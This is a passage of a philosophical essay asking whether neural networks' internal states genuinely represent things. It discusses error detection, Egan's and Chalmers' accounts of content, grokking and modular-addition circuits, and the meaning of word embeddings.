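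This reply relies on simpler states for quacking and feathers, which also need content. Buckner gives them more basic kinds of content that come from evolution and simple conditioning. His theory therefore supplements the history-based accounts but cannot replace them.

Ravens protect their hidden food when another raven is watching, but they might be responding only to the other bird's visible gaze. Buckner and two colleagues trained ravens to watch through a peephole while a person hid food, and then to steal it. The researchers then let each raven hide its own food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. The birds behaved as they did when another raven was watching, although there was no gaze to see. Buckner concludes that they had represented seeing all along, but some sceptics about animal minds remain unconvinced. A similar experiment would test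 whether the cow classifier takes up new cues to cows when it is allowed to learn from its mistakes on beaches.

### From training to self-checking

Whether a network meets the demand depends on its stage of training or use. Bickhard discusses trained networks only in general terms, so most of the verdicts below come from applying the theories' definitions to cases that the theorists do not discuss.

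| Stage | Bickhard | Mamak and Miłkowski | Buckner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on labelled examples | No content: the check is outside the network | No content, unless the network compares channels itself | No content of the forward-looking kind: the labels supply the standard |
| Deployment with fixed weights | No content in a classifier that only sorts inputs | As in training | No forward-looking content: the network revises nothing |
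| Agents that learn from prediction errors | Possible, if expected outcomes guide the choice of action | Possible, if the comparison guides action | The best case, if the agent learns to track things better |
| Models that check their own work | Possible, if the model acts on an expected outcome | Possible, if it detects real inconsistencies | At most while the correction lasts |

During training, a separate program compares the output with the label. If the single-weight classifier trained on the photograph of the cow on the beach, a step with $\eta = 0.1$ would lower the weight from 2.94 to about 2.85 and raise the probability of "cow" for a similar photograph from 0.05 to about 0.055. The error would change the network, but no activation in the network would indicate that an error had occurred.

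This verdict depends on what we count as part of the system. If the system includes the training program and the labels, the check happens inside it. But the labels came from people, so this larger system detects disagreement with their answers. Buckner excludes supervised learning because an outside "oracle" does what a theory of content is supposed to explain. He is more hopeful about self-supervised networks, such as language models, which learn by predicting parts of their own input. His theory, though, is mainly about whole animals exploring their surroundings.

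*What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) reaches the same conclusion as Bickhard about a deployed classifier with fixed weights. Its example is a network that has learned to judge age by wrinkles and classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old". The wrinkles are in the picture, so the network made no mistake from its own perspective. The same goes for the grass unit when it fails to respond to the cow on the beach.

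Buckner's theory has an odd consequence. If two copies of a self-supervised network finish training and only one has its weights fixed, both respond the same way to the next input, but only the copy that can still learn has forward-looking content. History-based theories avoid this consequence because the copies share a past. The consequence is also hard to accept in the case of a person with severe amnesia, who can no longer form lasting memories but can still mistake a rope for a snake. Bickhard and Miłkowski can call this an error because she may discover it on the spot. If she would make the same mistake again tomorrow, Buckner has more trouble explaining why her state is about snakes.

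A system can detect an error without changing its weights. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya simulated a small circuit in which a "salt" unit links looking at salt with white and tasting it with salty. If the "salt" and "tasting" units are active but "salty" is not, an error unit fires and inhibits "salt", which removes that hypothesis and leaves the weights the same.

Many reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards for their actions, compute an error of a similar kind:

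$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total reward the agent expects from its current situation, $r$ is the reward it then receives, and $V(s')$ is the total reward it expects from the next situation. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose an agent expects 0.9 at the end of the left route, but receives nothing and the run ends. Then $\delta$ is $-0.9$, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the expectation drops to 0.81. The comparison uses only the agent's own prediction and the result of its own action, even if a learning program outside the network does the subtraction.

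However, the expectation that failed was about reward. If a faulty program gives a reward of 0.9 when there is no food, $\delta$ is zero and the agent detects no error. To detect an error about food, it would need a separate expectation that fails when food is absent.

The sceptic can also object that an error unit merely covaries with something, in this case a mismatch between other states. The best answer is that the unit's activity changes what the system does next, in a way that tends to remove the mismatch. The system itself therefore responds differently to expectations that succeed and expectations that fail, a difference that the bare covariation in premise 3 leaves out. It is still disputed whether this difference amounts to content or only to the well-adjusted responsiveness that Hutto and Myin allow.

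Models that check their own work are a mixed case. A language model can write a program, run it, read the error message and correct the program while its weights stay fixed. The correction exists in the text the model is working on and in the activations it computes from that text. Running the program is a stronger check than rereading it, because the result does not come from the model. A model that only rereads its answer may approve it on the basis of the same mistaken association that produced it. (Whether a model's activations register its errors before any such check is a question for experiments.)

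Mamak and Miłkowski's theory fits this case well if the model compares what the program should do with what it did. For Buckner, the problem is that the correction may disappear with the context. A new session starts from the same weights, so it can repeat the mistake unless the system stores the correction where later sessions will read it.

### Animals that never find out

Many philosophers treat the frog that snaps at a pellet as a model case of misrepresentation. Fodor pointed out that frogs are prepared to go on snapping at pellets forever, so a theory on which a system misrepresents only if it can correct its errors seems unable to explain this case.

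Buckner accepts that the frog lacks forward-looking content, as do bacteria that steer by magnetic fields. Because he recognises several kinds of content, he can still attribute a simpler kind to the frog, one that comes from natural selection. Mamak and Miłkowski say that the frog's bug detectors may not represent anything if the frog registers no conflict when its tongue brings back a dummy. On Bickhard's account, the frog represents an opportunity to eat, provided it can register a failed attempt.

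Human vision raises a similar problem. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we measure them. The person can detect the error, but the visual system does not correct it. If the demand for error detection applied to each part of a system separately, the visual state behind the illusion might have no content. Buckner avoids this result by applying his theory to whole agents.

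A sceptic who denies content to a fixed classifier because it cannot discover its errors must also deny content to a frog that cannot discover its own. If the sceptic thinks the frog was wrong about the pellet, they need a different reason to deny that the classifier was wrong about the cow.

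## Content as a description supplied by interpreters

Millikan thinks the frog's state means roughly "food here", and Neander thinks it means "something small, dark and moving". In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan calls it "something of a fool's errand" to decide which is correct. In her view, the facts are that the state makes the frog snap and that it covaries with flies, food and small moving things, and we choose among the descriptions according to what we want to explain. If she is right, the sceptic and the realist could agree on every fact about a network and still describe it differently.

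### A function and a gloss

Egan's main example comes from David Marr's theory of vision. An early part of the visual system takes in the brightness at each point of an image and computes how the brightness changes. Marr's filter also smooths the image, but the simplified version here leaves that step out. A row of six points has brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. For each inner point, the filter adds the values on either side and subtracts twice the point's own value. The results are 0, 40, −40 and 0, and the sign changes where dark meets light.

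The calculation is the same whatever the numbers measure, and Egan suggests that the same device could be used for hearing. The device helps an animal see because sharp changes in brightness often mark the boundaries of objects in our surroundings. The mathematical function and facts like this together explain the animal's success. Egan calls the claim that the device "represents edges" an "intentional gloss", a convenient way to connect the mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain.

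She imagines an exact duplicate of a visual device on a planet where light behaves differently, so that its states covary with shadows instead of edges. Scientists there would say it represents shadows. A textbook for both planets might use the term "edgedow", which covers both edges and shadows. On Earth, "edge" and "edgedow" fit the device equally well, and the better word is whichever suits the readers.

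Egan writes mainly about people and animals, but she says that this kind of mathematical description also covers artificial computers. The single-weight classifier computes $1/(1+e^{-2.94c})$. This function and the fact that the background matches the animal in 950 of the 1,000 photographs together explain why the classifier's answers are usually right. People can say that the cue $c$ represents cows if they want to sort animals, or grass if they want to sort landscapes.

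### Two kinds of mistake

Premise 1 requires a satisfaction condition that can fail while the state keeps its content. A gloss provides one, but only relative to a task. For example, Marr's filter may respond to a shadow in dim light. If the task is to see objects, the filter has misrepresented the shadow as an edge, even though it performed its usual calculation.

A device can also get the calculation wrong. For the cow on the beach, the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.05, which is the correct value of its function. If a memory fault had produced 0.5 instead, the classifier would have miscomputed, whatever was in the photograph. When people talk about a network's errors, they usually mean that it computed its function correctly but the answer was wrong for the task.

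On this account, premise 1 no longer separates states that really have content from states that don't. Any state that a system uses to perform a task can be given content, and can therefore be wrong, once somebody specifies the task. Tree rings don't qualify, because the tree doesn't use them to keep track of its age. The sceptic would then be right that people supply the standard of error, but people would also supply it for the frog.

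Shea would reply that training can fix the task without an onlooker's help. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects to a later step in Shea's theory, which gives a state the content that explains the system's success without relying on a further correlation. That step is why the grass unit came out as representing cows. Egan points out that the competing correlations are all objective and that the system exploits each of them. The explanation that mentions only cows is shorter, which is an advantage for the people who read it.

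Shea insists that explanatory relations are objective. He also argues that anyone who accepts the functions and correlations he describes is left with "only a dispute about the appropriateness of the label 'representation'". Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal. She thinks the internal states and their correlations already explain success and failure, so content adds nothing essential.

Shea has the better argument about the task. Because 50 photographs had a misleading background, training favoured finding cows over finding grass, regardless of what any theorist prefers. But this shows only what the classifier as a whole does well. Showing that a unit inside it represents cows takes a further argument, and Egan's objection applies to that argument.

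### Making the best sense of a system

Interpretationists also begin with an interpreter but give that interpreter less choice. On their view, a system has whatever beliefs and goals make the best sense of its behaviour. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes how Donald Davidson and David Lewis set out this project in the 1970s. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and must work out what he believes, wants and means. Davidson allowed only facts about behaviour. For a neural network, Chalmers would use its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment.

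Behaviour alone doesn't settle what a system represents. Chalmers thinks a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, which makes sense of its turning the heating on. But if we added 20 to both figures at every reading, so that it represented 80 and aimed at 90, its behaviour would make equally good sense. Davidson's principle of charity excludes the second interpretation by favouring those that make a system mostly right about its surroundings.

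The principle of charity allows for error, because the best overall interpretation may still make the system wrong on some occasions. But it does not solve the disjunction problem. The interpretation "horse or cow seen at night" makes the animal right every time, so it is more charitable than "horse". An interpretationist has to add a preference for simpler or more natural contents, and then has to answer Egan's question of whose preference that is.

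Chalmers argues that a theory of content must specify what the contents are and when a system has an attitude, such as belief or desire, to one of them. Finding the concepts in a network is not enough, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, since expecting an earthquake is different from aiming at one. Satisfaction conditions also depend on both the proposition and the attitude. The concept of the Golden Gate Bridge is neither true nor false by itself, but the proposition that the bridge is large can be. The attitude determines whether a proposition has to be true or has to be brought about.

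Most theories base these conditions on information, use or both, and Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves the content indeterminate. He disagrees with Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, because he regards it as a test that a theory of content must pass, not as part of what fixes the content.

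Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought logging" program that would list a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he proposes "generalised" attitudes that even a thermostat can have. He concedes that a description of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better, but argues that attitudes are still useful because people can understand them and because they give reasons and capture generalisations. A sceptic can accept all of this, since none of it settles whether a generalised attitude has content of its own.

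### Models that represent as a whole

Lewis wanted to interpret Karl as a whole, not each of his neurons. Duede similarly argues that a trained network can represent something as a whole even if we cannot interpret its parts separately. He compares linear regressions, in which nearly every term corresponds to some aspect of the thing described, with lattice gas models, which simulate a fluid by applying simple rules on a grid in discrete time steps. The spaces between the grid's points correspond to nothing in a real fluid, but the model still represents the fluid's large-scale flow.

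Duede thinks trained networks are more like the lattice gas. Their inputs and outputs stand for features of a real target, so they represent that target. But he sees "no good reason" to think that their units and layers represent particular aspects of it. One of his examples is a network that Jha and colleagues (2018) trained to predict the energy change when a material forms from its elements. They found that the first layer grouped elements much as the periodic table does and that later layers responded to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned "essential domain knowledge". Duede replies that this conclusion assumes the layers represent such things. He adds that repeating the training would change what each unit contributes, so we should not expect a unit to have a stable meaning.

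This argument rests on a lack of evidence, so new evidence could change its conclusion. The successful edits to Othello-GPT's board state are a good reason to interpret one part of that network (a direction in activation space, not a single unit), but they don't justify interpreting the parts of networks in general.

If the network represents only as a whole, its prediction about a material can be wrong even though no hidden state is wrong about anything. The sceptic can accept this, because people make the network represent its target by interpreting its inputs and outputs.

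### Whether a gloss can explain a failure

Egan does leave networks with one kind of content that belongs to the theory and not to the gloss. A state that serves as the input or output of a mathematical function represents a number or another mathematical object. Facchin's *Troubles with mathematical contents* argues that even this content is indeterminate. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high means "true", but "or" if high means "false". Connecting it to more circuits doesn't settle which function it computes, because we can swap the two meanings everywhere. Similarly, if we reverse the signs we assign to both the cow classifier's cue and its weight, their product stays the same.

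Egan can accept some of this, since she says mathematical content also has a pragmatic rationale. But then the only facts independent of interpreters are the physical states and their causal relations, which the sceptic never denied.

Facchin also argues that Egan cannot explain certain failures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier gives it the wrong label with high confidence. Other classifiers often give the altered photograph the same wrong label, even if they have different weights and numbers of layers. Facchin infers that the mathematics inside the classifiers cannot explain their shared mistake. He notes that researchers instead appeal to what the networks represent. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), for instance, attribute such mistakes to features that help a classifier label ordinary photographs correctly but lead to the wrong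 label after a slight alteration.

This shows that a list of weights is a poor explanation, but it doesn't show that a good explanation needs content. Egan's explanations also include facts about the environment, and different networks might rely on the same patterns in photographs of cows. That would explain the shared mistake without assuming that the networks represent anything. Facchin doubts this reply because the mistakes carry over between classifiers with different training sets. But two collections of animal photographs can easily contain the same patterns.

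Facchin makes a stronger point in a footnote. If I reach for a cup and miss, saying that part of my brain got the square root of 75 wrong doesn't explain the miss, but it does if the 75 was an estimate of depth. Egan can answer that the number normally covaries with depth and guides the arm, and that this time it was off. That explains the miss. However, "off" implies that the number should have matched the depth, and Egan has to say that this standard comes from our interest in how people grasp cups.

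The cow on the beach fits her account well. The classifier failed because it relies on the background, which is misleading here. Saying that it misrepresented the cow only redescribes the failure without explaining it.

### Interpretations that predict better

A gloss is not arbitrary, because some interpretations make false predictions. Chalmers discusses an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) on the language model GPT-J, which completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activations in different places to see which restorations brought the answer back. Apart from activations just before the output, those in a middle layer mattered most. Researchers can modify this layer so that the model answers "Rome", and it will then also advise someone who wants to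 see the tower to fly to Rome.

When the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". This result fits poorly with the interpretation that the model now believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. It is better predicted by a narrower interpretation, that the edit changed how the model responds to mentions of the tower but not to mentions of Rome.

So researchers can discover that an interpretation of a network is wrong. This supports realism about the network's internal states and what they do, a realism Egan already accepts. According to the publisher's summary of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, representations are real causes of behaviour and only their content is a gloss. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call realism about representational states and pragmatism about their content "uneasy bedfellows". One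 reason for unease is that researchers often find a state by looking for a particular content, as they did with "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. Still, the state would have had the same effects if nobody had labelled it.

Realism about content needs more than the results of interventions, because "cow" and "grass" fit every result from the single-weight classifier equally well. Shea would choose between them by looking at the classifier's training, and Egan by asking what we want to explain.

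Egan's view also raises a problem for sceptics who think that people have content of their own and networks do not. As Facchin observes, the interests that guide an interpreter themselves have content. If that content also came from an interpreter, we would need another interpreter to supply it, and so on. Egan avoids assuming such content in her theory of how the mind computes, because such a theory should eventually explain it. But that leaves the sceptic without an account of why an interpreter's thoughts have content when a network's states do not.

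## Whether reaching a low loss explains what a network does

Premise 3 holds that training yields only states that covary with features of the data, and that the weights end up near a minimum of the loss. Researchers have compared networks with equally low loss and found that they often work in different ways. This counts against a common way of defending the first claim with the second, which is to argue that because training only reduces the loss, a trained network can contain only the correlations that reduced it.

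### What "near a minimum" means

In *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning*, David Balduzzi points out that finding even a local minimum is typically infeasible, so people accept weights that come close to one. With millions of weights, engineers usually stop training while the slope of the loss is still nonzero for many of them.

A minimum is also rarely a single setting of the weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analyse deep linear networks, which leave out the fixed function $g$ that other networks apply at each unit. Such a network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W^1$ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by $W^2$ to get the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

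$$(W^2 Q^{-1})(Q W^1)\,x = W^2 W^1 x$$

so infinitely many settings give the same output for every input, and therefore the same loss. With one hidden unit, $Q$ is just a number. If the weights are 2 and 5, an input of 3 gives an activation of 6 and an output of 30. Weights of 4 and 2.5 give an activation of 12 and the same output.

These differences matter little for the argument, because the hidden layer carries the same information in another form. The defence of premise 3 faces a more serious problem if networks with the same loss reach their answers by different methods.

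### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then replaced the labels with random ones and trained the networks again. These are the results for a small version of a network called Inception, without any of the usual techniques that discourage memorising:

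| Labels in training | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100.0% | 9.78% |

Guessing would give about 10%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.20% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

A perfect fit to the training set therefore can't explain why only one of the Inception networks does well on new photographs. These networks had different labels to fit, so they minimised different losses. But Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels, and the networks still fitted the training set perfectly. If half of the photographs keep their true labels and the other half get random ones, the network is as accurate on the first half as one trained on that half alone, but it gives a wrong answer for about nine in ten of the others. So a low loss on one set of photographs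 doesn't determine what a network does with the rest.

Something other than low loss must select among the networks that fit the training data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, discuss the common proposal that gradient descent has a built-in bias towards simple solutions, and that simple solutions work well on new data. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for linear models, gradient descent favours the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training has such biases but know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity to its success on new data. Which models count as simple also depends on the language used to describe them. A sceptic who appeals to the simplest minimum of the loss, instead of just a minimum, therefore still has an incomplete explanation.

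*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports an experiment in which networks were trained on photographs with random labels, then retrained on new photographs with true labels. The earlier training sometimes helped, because the networks had picked up properties of the photographs themselves. It could also hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised. This result fits the sceptic's view quite well, because the networks' states came to covary with features of the images even though the labels carried no information about what the images showed.

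### From memorised answers to an algorithm

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 positions, 100 + 50 goes one full turn and lands on 37. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the other 8,939 for testing. A network that had memorised the answer to every training pair would have a very low training loss but no basis for answering the rest.

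Power and colleagues (2022) found that small Transformers can fit their training problems early and learn to answer new ones much later, a delay known as "grokking". Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, give the example of a network trained on division modulo 97. It got at least 99% of its training problems right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on new problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps after that, and reached 99% only after about 79,000 steps.

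In separate work from the Othello study, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network eventually does when it adds. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn each number $a$ into an angle $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and store the angle's sine and cosine.
2. Add the two angles with the identity $\cos(\omega a + \omega b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$ and a similar one for the sine.
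3. Give every candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$, add up the scores for several values of $k$, and choose the highest total.

The score is 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. For 100 + 50, the values $k = 1$ and $k = 40$ show why one value of $k$ is not enough:

| Candidate answer | Score for $k = 1$ | Score for $k = 40$ | Total |
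|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 38 | 0.998 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 54 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

With $k = 1$ alone, 38 scores almost as well as 37, and with $k = 40$ alone, 54 does too. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues' networks used between three and eight values of $k$.

Nanda and colleagues checked their account by examining the weights and by removing parts of the computation at particular frequencies. They also divided training into three phases, in which the network first memorises the training pairs, then gradually builds the general algorithm, and finally loses the parts that did the memorising. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the parts needed for the general algorithm exist before the loss on new problems drops sharply, but the memorised solution interferes with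 them until the last phase. Two copies of the network saved at different times could therefore answer every training problem correctly even though one relies mostly on memorised answers and the other uses trigonometry.

The training loss need not be exactly equal in the two copies, and many of these experiments also use weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A sceptic can fairly say that training was still reducing the sum of the loss and this penalty. That may help explain why the memorised parts disappeared, although Sheppard and colleagues note that the delayed improvement can also happen without weight decay. But Nanda and colleagues had to look inside the network to find that it now adds angles, because a smaller sum doesn't show this.

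Later work has found the same algorithm in other networks. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network that adds numbers presented as pictures shows the same delay and uses the same trigonometric identities. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that changing the training settings can produce different circuits for this task, but argues that they share one abstract algorithm.

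### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of the insides of networks. It uses networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so that each network draws one picture. Drawing a hidden unit's activations in the same way shows what the unit contributes.

One of their networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked. The software then made random changes to the networks behind those images to produce the next set. After many rounds, visitors had bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted its network into ordinary layers, gave a second network the same layers but random weights, and trained it to copy the skull. Training used all 65,536 pixels for 100,000 steps and reduced the average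 squared error, and the two skulls look the same.

The Picbreeder network and the trained network are organised differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the output layer, and the hidden units form a disorderly patchwork. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the trained network produce meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's organisation "unified" and "factored", and the trained network's "fractured" and "entangled". They write that the loss "reveals nothing about the nature of the internal representations".

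The trained network might have the same orderly structure in different coordinates, like the linear networks that differ only by a matrix $Q$. To check, Kumar and colleagues redrew the activations along their main directions of variation and also changed the weights in random directions. The disorder remained, as it did in networks built only from rectified linear units. But the evidence is limited. It is largely pictures that people judge by eye, and the detailed comparisons cover only a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

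The contrast doesn't depend on Picbreeder's unusual method. Sheppard and colleagues used gradient descent to train networks that draw the butterfly, and made the hidden units more regular by adding a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the error in the picture. In one version, a helper network compresses each hidden unit's activations over the whole image into two numbers and reconstructs them, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ measures the reconstruction error. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this added term, which only rewards activations that are easy to compress and doesn't specify what a hidden unit should stand for.

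Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether such differences matter when the outputs are the same. They call a network's representation "underspecified" by the loss, meaning that the loss does not determine which of several representations the network will have. In one test, they built a network by hand that computes $y = |x|$ as $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, so that one later weight can set the slope on both sides of zero. They also trained ordinary networks to fit the same curve.

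They then retrained every network on positive values of $x$ only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it back 20 times. Afterwards, the hand-built network had kept the curve for negative values much better than the others did, as long as the slope changed in small enough steps. It lost this advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth, which doesn't fit its symmetrical design. The Picbreeder networks also kept more of their original images than ordinary trained networks did, except when the retraining painted an X on one side of the skull.

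Two networks can produce the same output for every input and still respond differently to further training. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) likewise argues that representations that look equivalent from the outputs alone can behave differently when someone intervenes on them.

### What this does to premise 3

These experiments show that we can't infer what a network contains from what training minimises. We have to describe a network's internal organisation to explain why it can solve sums that were not in its training data, or why retraining it on one side of a curve damages its fit on the other. Premise 3 could still be true, but the sceptic needs another argument for it.

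The experiments also don't show that the organisation has satisfaction conditions. A snowflake is orderly and symmetrical, but nothing in it is correct or incorrect. Kumar and colleagues write that the Picbreeder network "does know" that the skull is symmetric, but their evidence is that it computes both sides largely with the same weights. To count this as a representation of symmetry, we would also need to know what would make it false.

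The rotation algorithm shows how large this gap is. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* points out that, apart from zero, multiplication modulo 113 has the same kind of structure as addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 113, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 9 is $3^2$ and 81 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^6$, which has remainder 51. The same rotations can therefore add positions on a clock with 112 hours or multiply numbers modulo 113. Whether a given angle stands for an hour or for a number to be multiplied depends on what people decided the inputs and outputs stand for, not on the rotations alone.

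Lehman and Stanley describe a similar problem for $y = |x|$. Between −1 and 1, this function is identical to a triangle wave, which keeps rising and falling outside that range. At $x = 3$, the hand-built network gives 3, but the triangle wave gives 1. If the network learned only from points between −1 and 1, those points don't determine which value is correct. Lehman and Stanley say the best choice may be "latent in an experimenter's intent", which is very close to what the sceptic says in step 4.

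The sceptic can therefore revise premise 3. Training yields organised states that covary with features of the data, and neither the covariation nor the organisation fixes a satisfaction condition. Saxe and colleagues' mathematics gives this version some support. One of their examples is a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, much as children learn broad categories before narrow ones. The reason is that the broad distinction accounts for more of the correlation between items and properties. If $s$ is the strength of a distinction, the time needed to learn it is roughly

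$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\tau$ sets the pace of learning and $\varepsilon$ is the small strength at which the distinction starts. A distinction that is twice as strong takes a little over half as long. Something that looks like conceptual knowledge thus grows out of correlations and small random weights. But this exact result holds for linear networks whose inputs are almost uncorrelated with one another. It also describes where the organisation came from, and a defender of content such as Shea already agrees that content can originate in correlations and feedback.

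Modular addition gives the sceptic's opponents a better case. Halfway through training, the network contains a general mechanism that favours 37 for 100 + 50, along with memorised associations that may push it towards a different answer. If the pair was not in the training set, the network never received a label for it, but we could still call a wrong answer an error because the memorised associations interfered with the mechanism. This comes closer to a standard of the network's own than a mismatch with a label does.

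However, calling the memorised parts "interference" assumes that the new problems matter more than the training problems. The memorised parts first brought the training loss down, and at that stage they gave the right answers to the training problems. We could equally say that the general mechanism interferes with them. The mechanism alone gives no reason to prefer either description. A reason would have to come from the network's history, from how it uses its states or from our own interests.

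### Deriving meaning from optimisation

In 2015, Balduzzi tried to define meaning and representation using optimisation alone. On his definition, the meaning of a function's output is the set of inputs that produce it. When the single-weight classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.95, the output means the set of all photographs with grass. Every photograph that produces the output belongs to that set, so this is the disjunction problem again. Balduzzi accepts that a function's output is neither true nor false.

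He introduces accuracy through his definition of a representation as a function that locally solves an optimisation problem. On this definition, a trained network represents the ideal solution, which is the function in its family with the lowest expected loss. The more similarly the two sort inputs, the better the network represents that solution. Expected loss covers every case the data source could produce, not only the training examples. This is an advantage over training loss, because a network that has only memorised 3,830 sums has a high expected loss over all 12,769.

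The definition also gives a standard that a network can fail to meet, but the standard varies with the family of functions. Among classifiers with one weight on the background, the trained classifier is identical to the ideal one, so it was not inaccurate when it gave the cow on the beach a probability of 0.05. If the family also includes classifiers that use the shape detector, the ideal one weighs both cues equally and gives that photograph a probability of 0.5 if the detector fires. By that standard the trained classifier is inaccurate, although it has not changed.

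Balduzzi presents his definitions as provisional, and they work well for his purpose of describing how the parts of a learning system fit together. We can also use them to treat each layer as a solution to its own optimisation problem, given what the other layers do. But under these definitions, a network is accurate or inaccurate about an ideal function, and that function is about cows only if the labels are about cows.

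## Whether language models' states concern text or the world

A language model may complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". If training has given the hidden states behind this answer a satisfaction condition, that condition might be that Canberra is the capital of Australia, or only that "Canberra" is a likely next word in texts like this one. The states can be wrong about Australia only if they have the first condition, because states with the second can be wrong only about text.

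Pre-training, the first stage of training, seems to favour the view that a language model's states concern text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that follows. If the passage continues with "Sydney" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30 nats, whether the writer was mistaken, joking or writing a novel.

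### What a word embedding describes

Word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, is much simpler than a modern language model. According to a talk announcement from Umeå University, it was one of the first widely applied methods for producing word embeddings, in which each word gets its own list of numbers.

One common version of the algorithm learns to tell real pairs of words from random ones. A real pair consists of a word $w$ and a word $c$ that occurs within a few places of it in the training text. For each real pair, the algorithm makes a false one by replacing $c$ with a randomly drawn word $r$. Every word has an embedding $v$ and a second vector $u$ for the occasions when it is the neighbour. The loss is

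$$\ell = -\ln \sigma(u_c\cdot v_w) - \ln\big(1-\sigma(u_r\cdot v_w)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The product $u_c\cdot v_w$ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability that the pair is real. Suppose "Canberra" and "Australia" form a real pair 19 times as often as a false one. If the vectors are long enough to fit all the pairs at once, the best product for this pair is the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.94, which gives a probability of 0.95. The grass cue got the same weight because training fits a probability to a frequency in both cases, but here the frequency concerns only which words occur near each other.

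In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory analyses an algorithm of this kind using Millikan's theory that a signal's content depends on what its consumer needs. He concludes that embeddings are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's name for signals that both describe and direct. A beaver's tail slap, for example, reports danger and directs other beavers to dive. An embedding describes the contexts in which its word appears, and presumably directs the rest of the algorithm towards some neighbouring words and away from others.

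On this account, the embedding of "Canberra" is correct if the word appears in the contexts that the embedding describes. If a word occurs only three times in the training text, its embedding may fit those passages but misdescribe how people use the word elsewhere, which would make it incorrect if texts outside the training data count.

Mallory also argues that changing one embedding into another corresponds to a change in what they represent. In a well-known result from an early language model, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". If Mallory's account extends to this case, the change is from the contexts of "king" to those of "queen", where "she" is more common than "he", so the result need not show that the model had learned something about monarchs.

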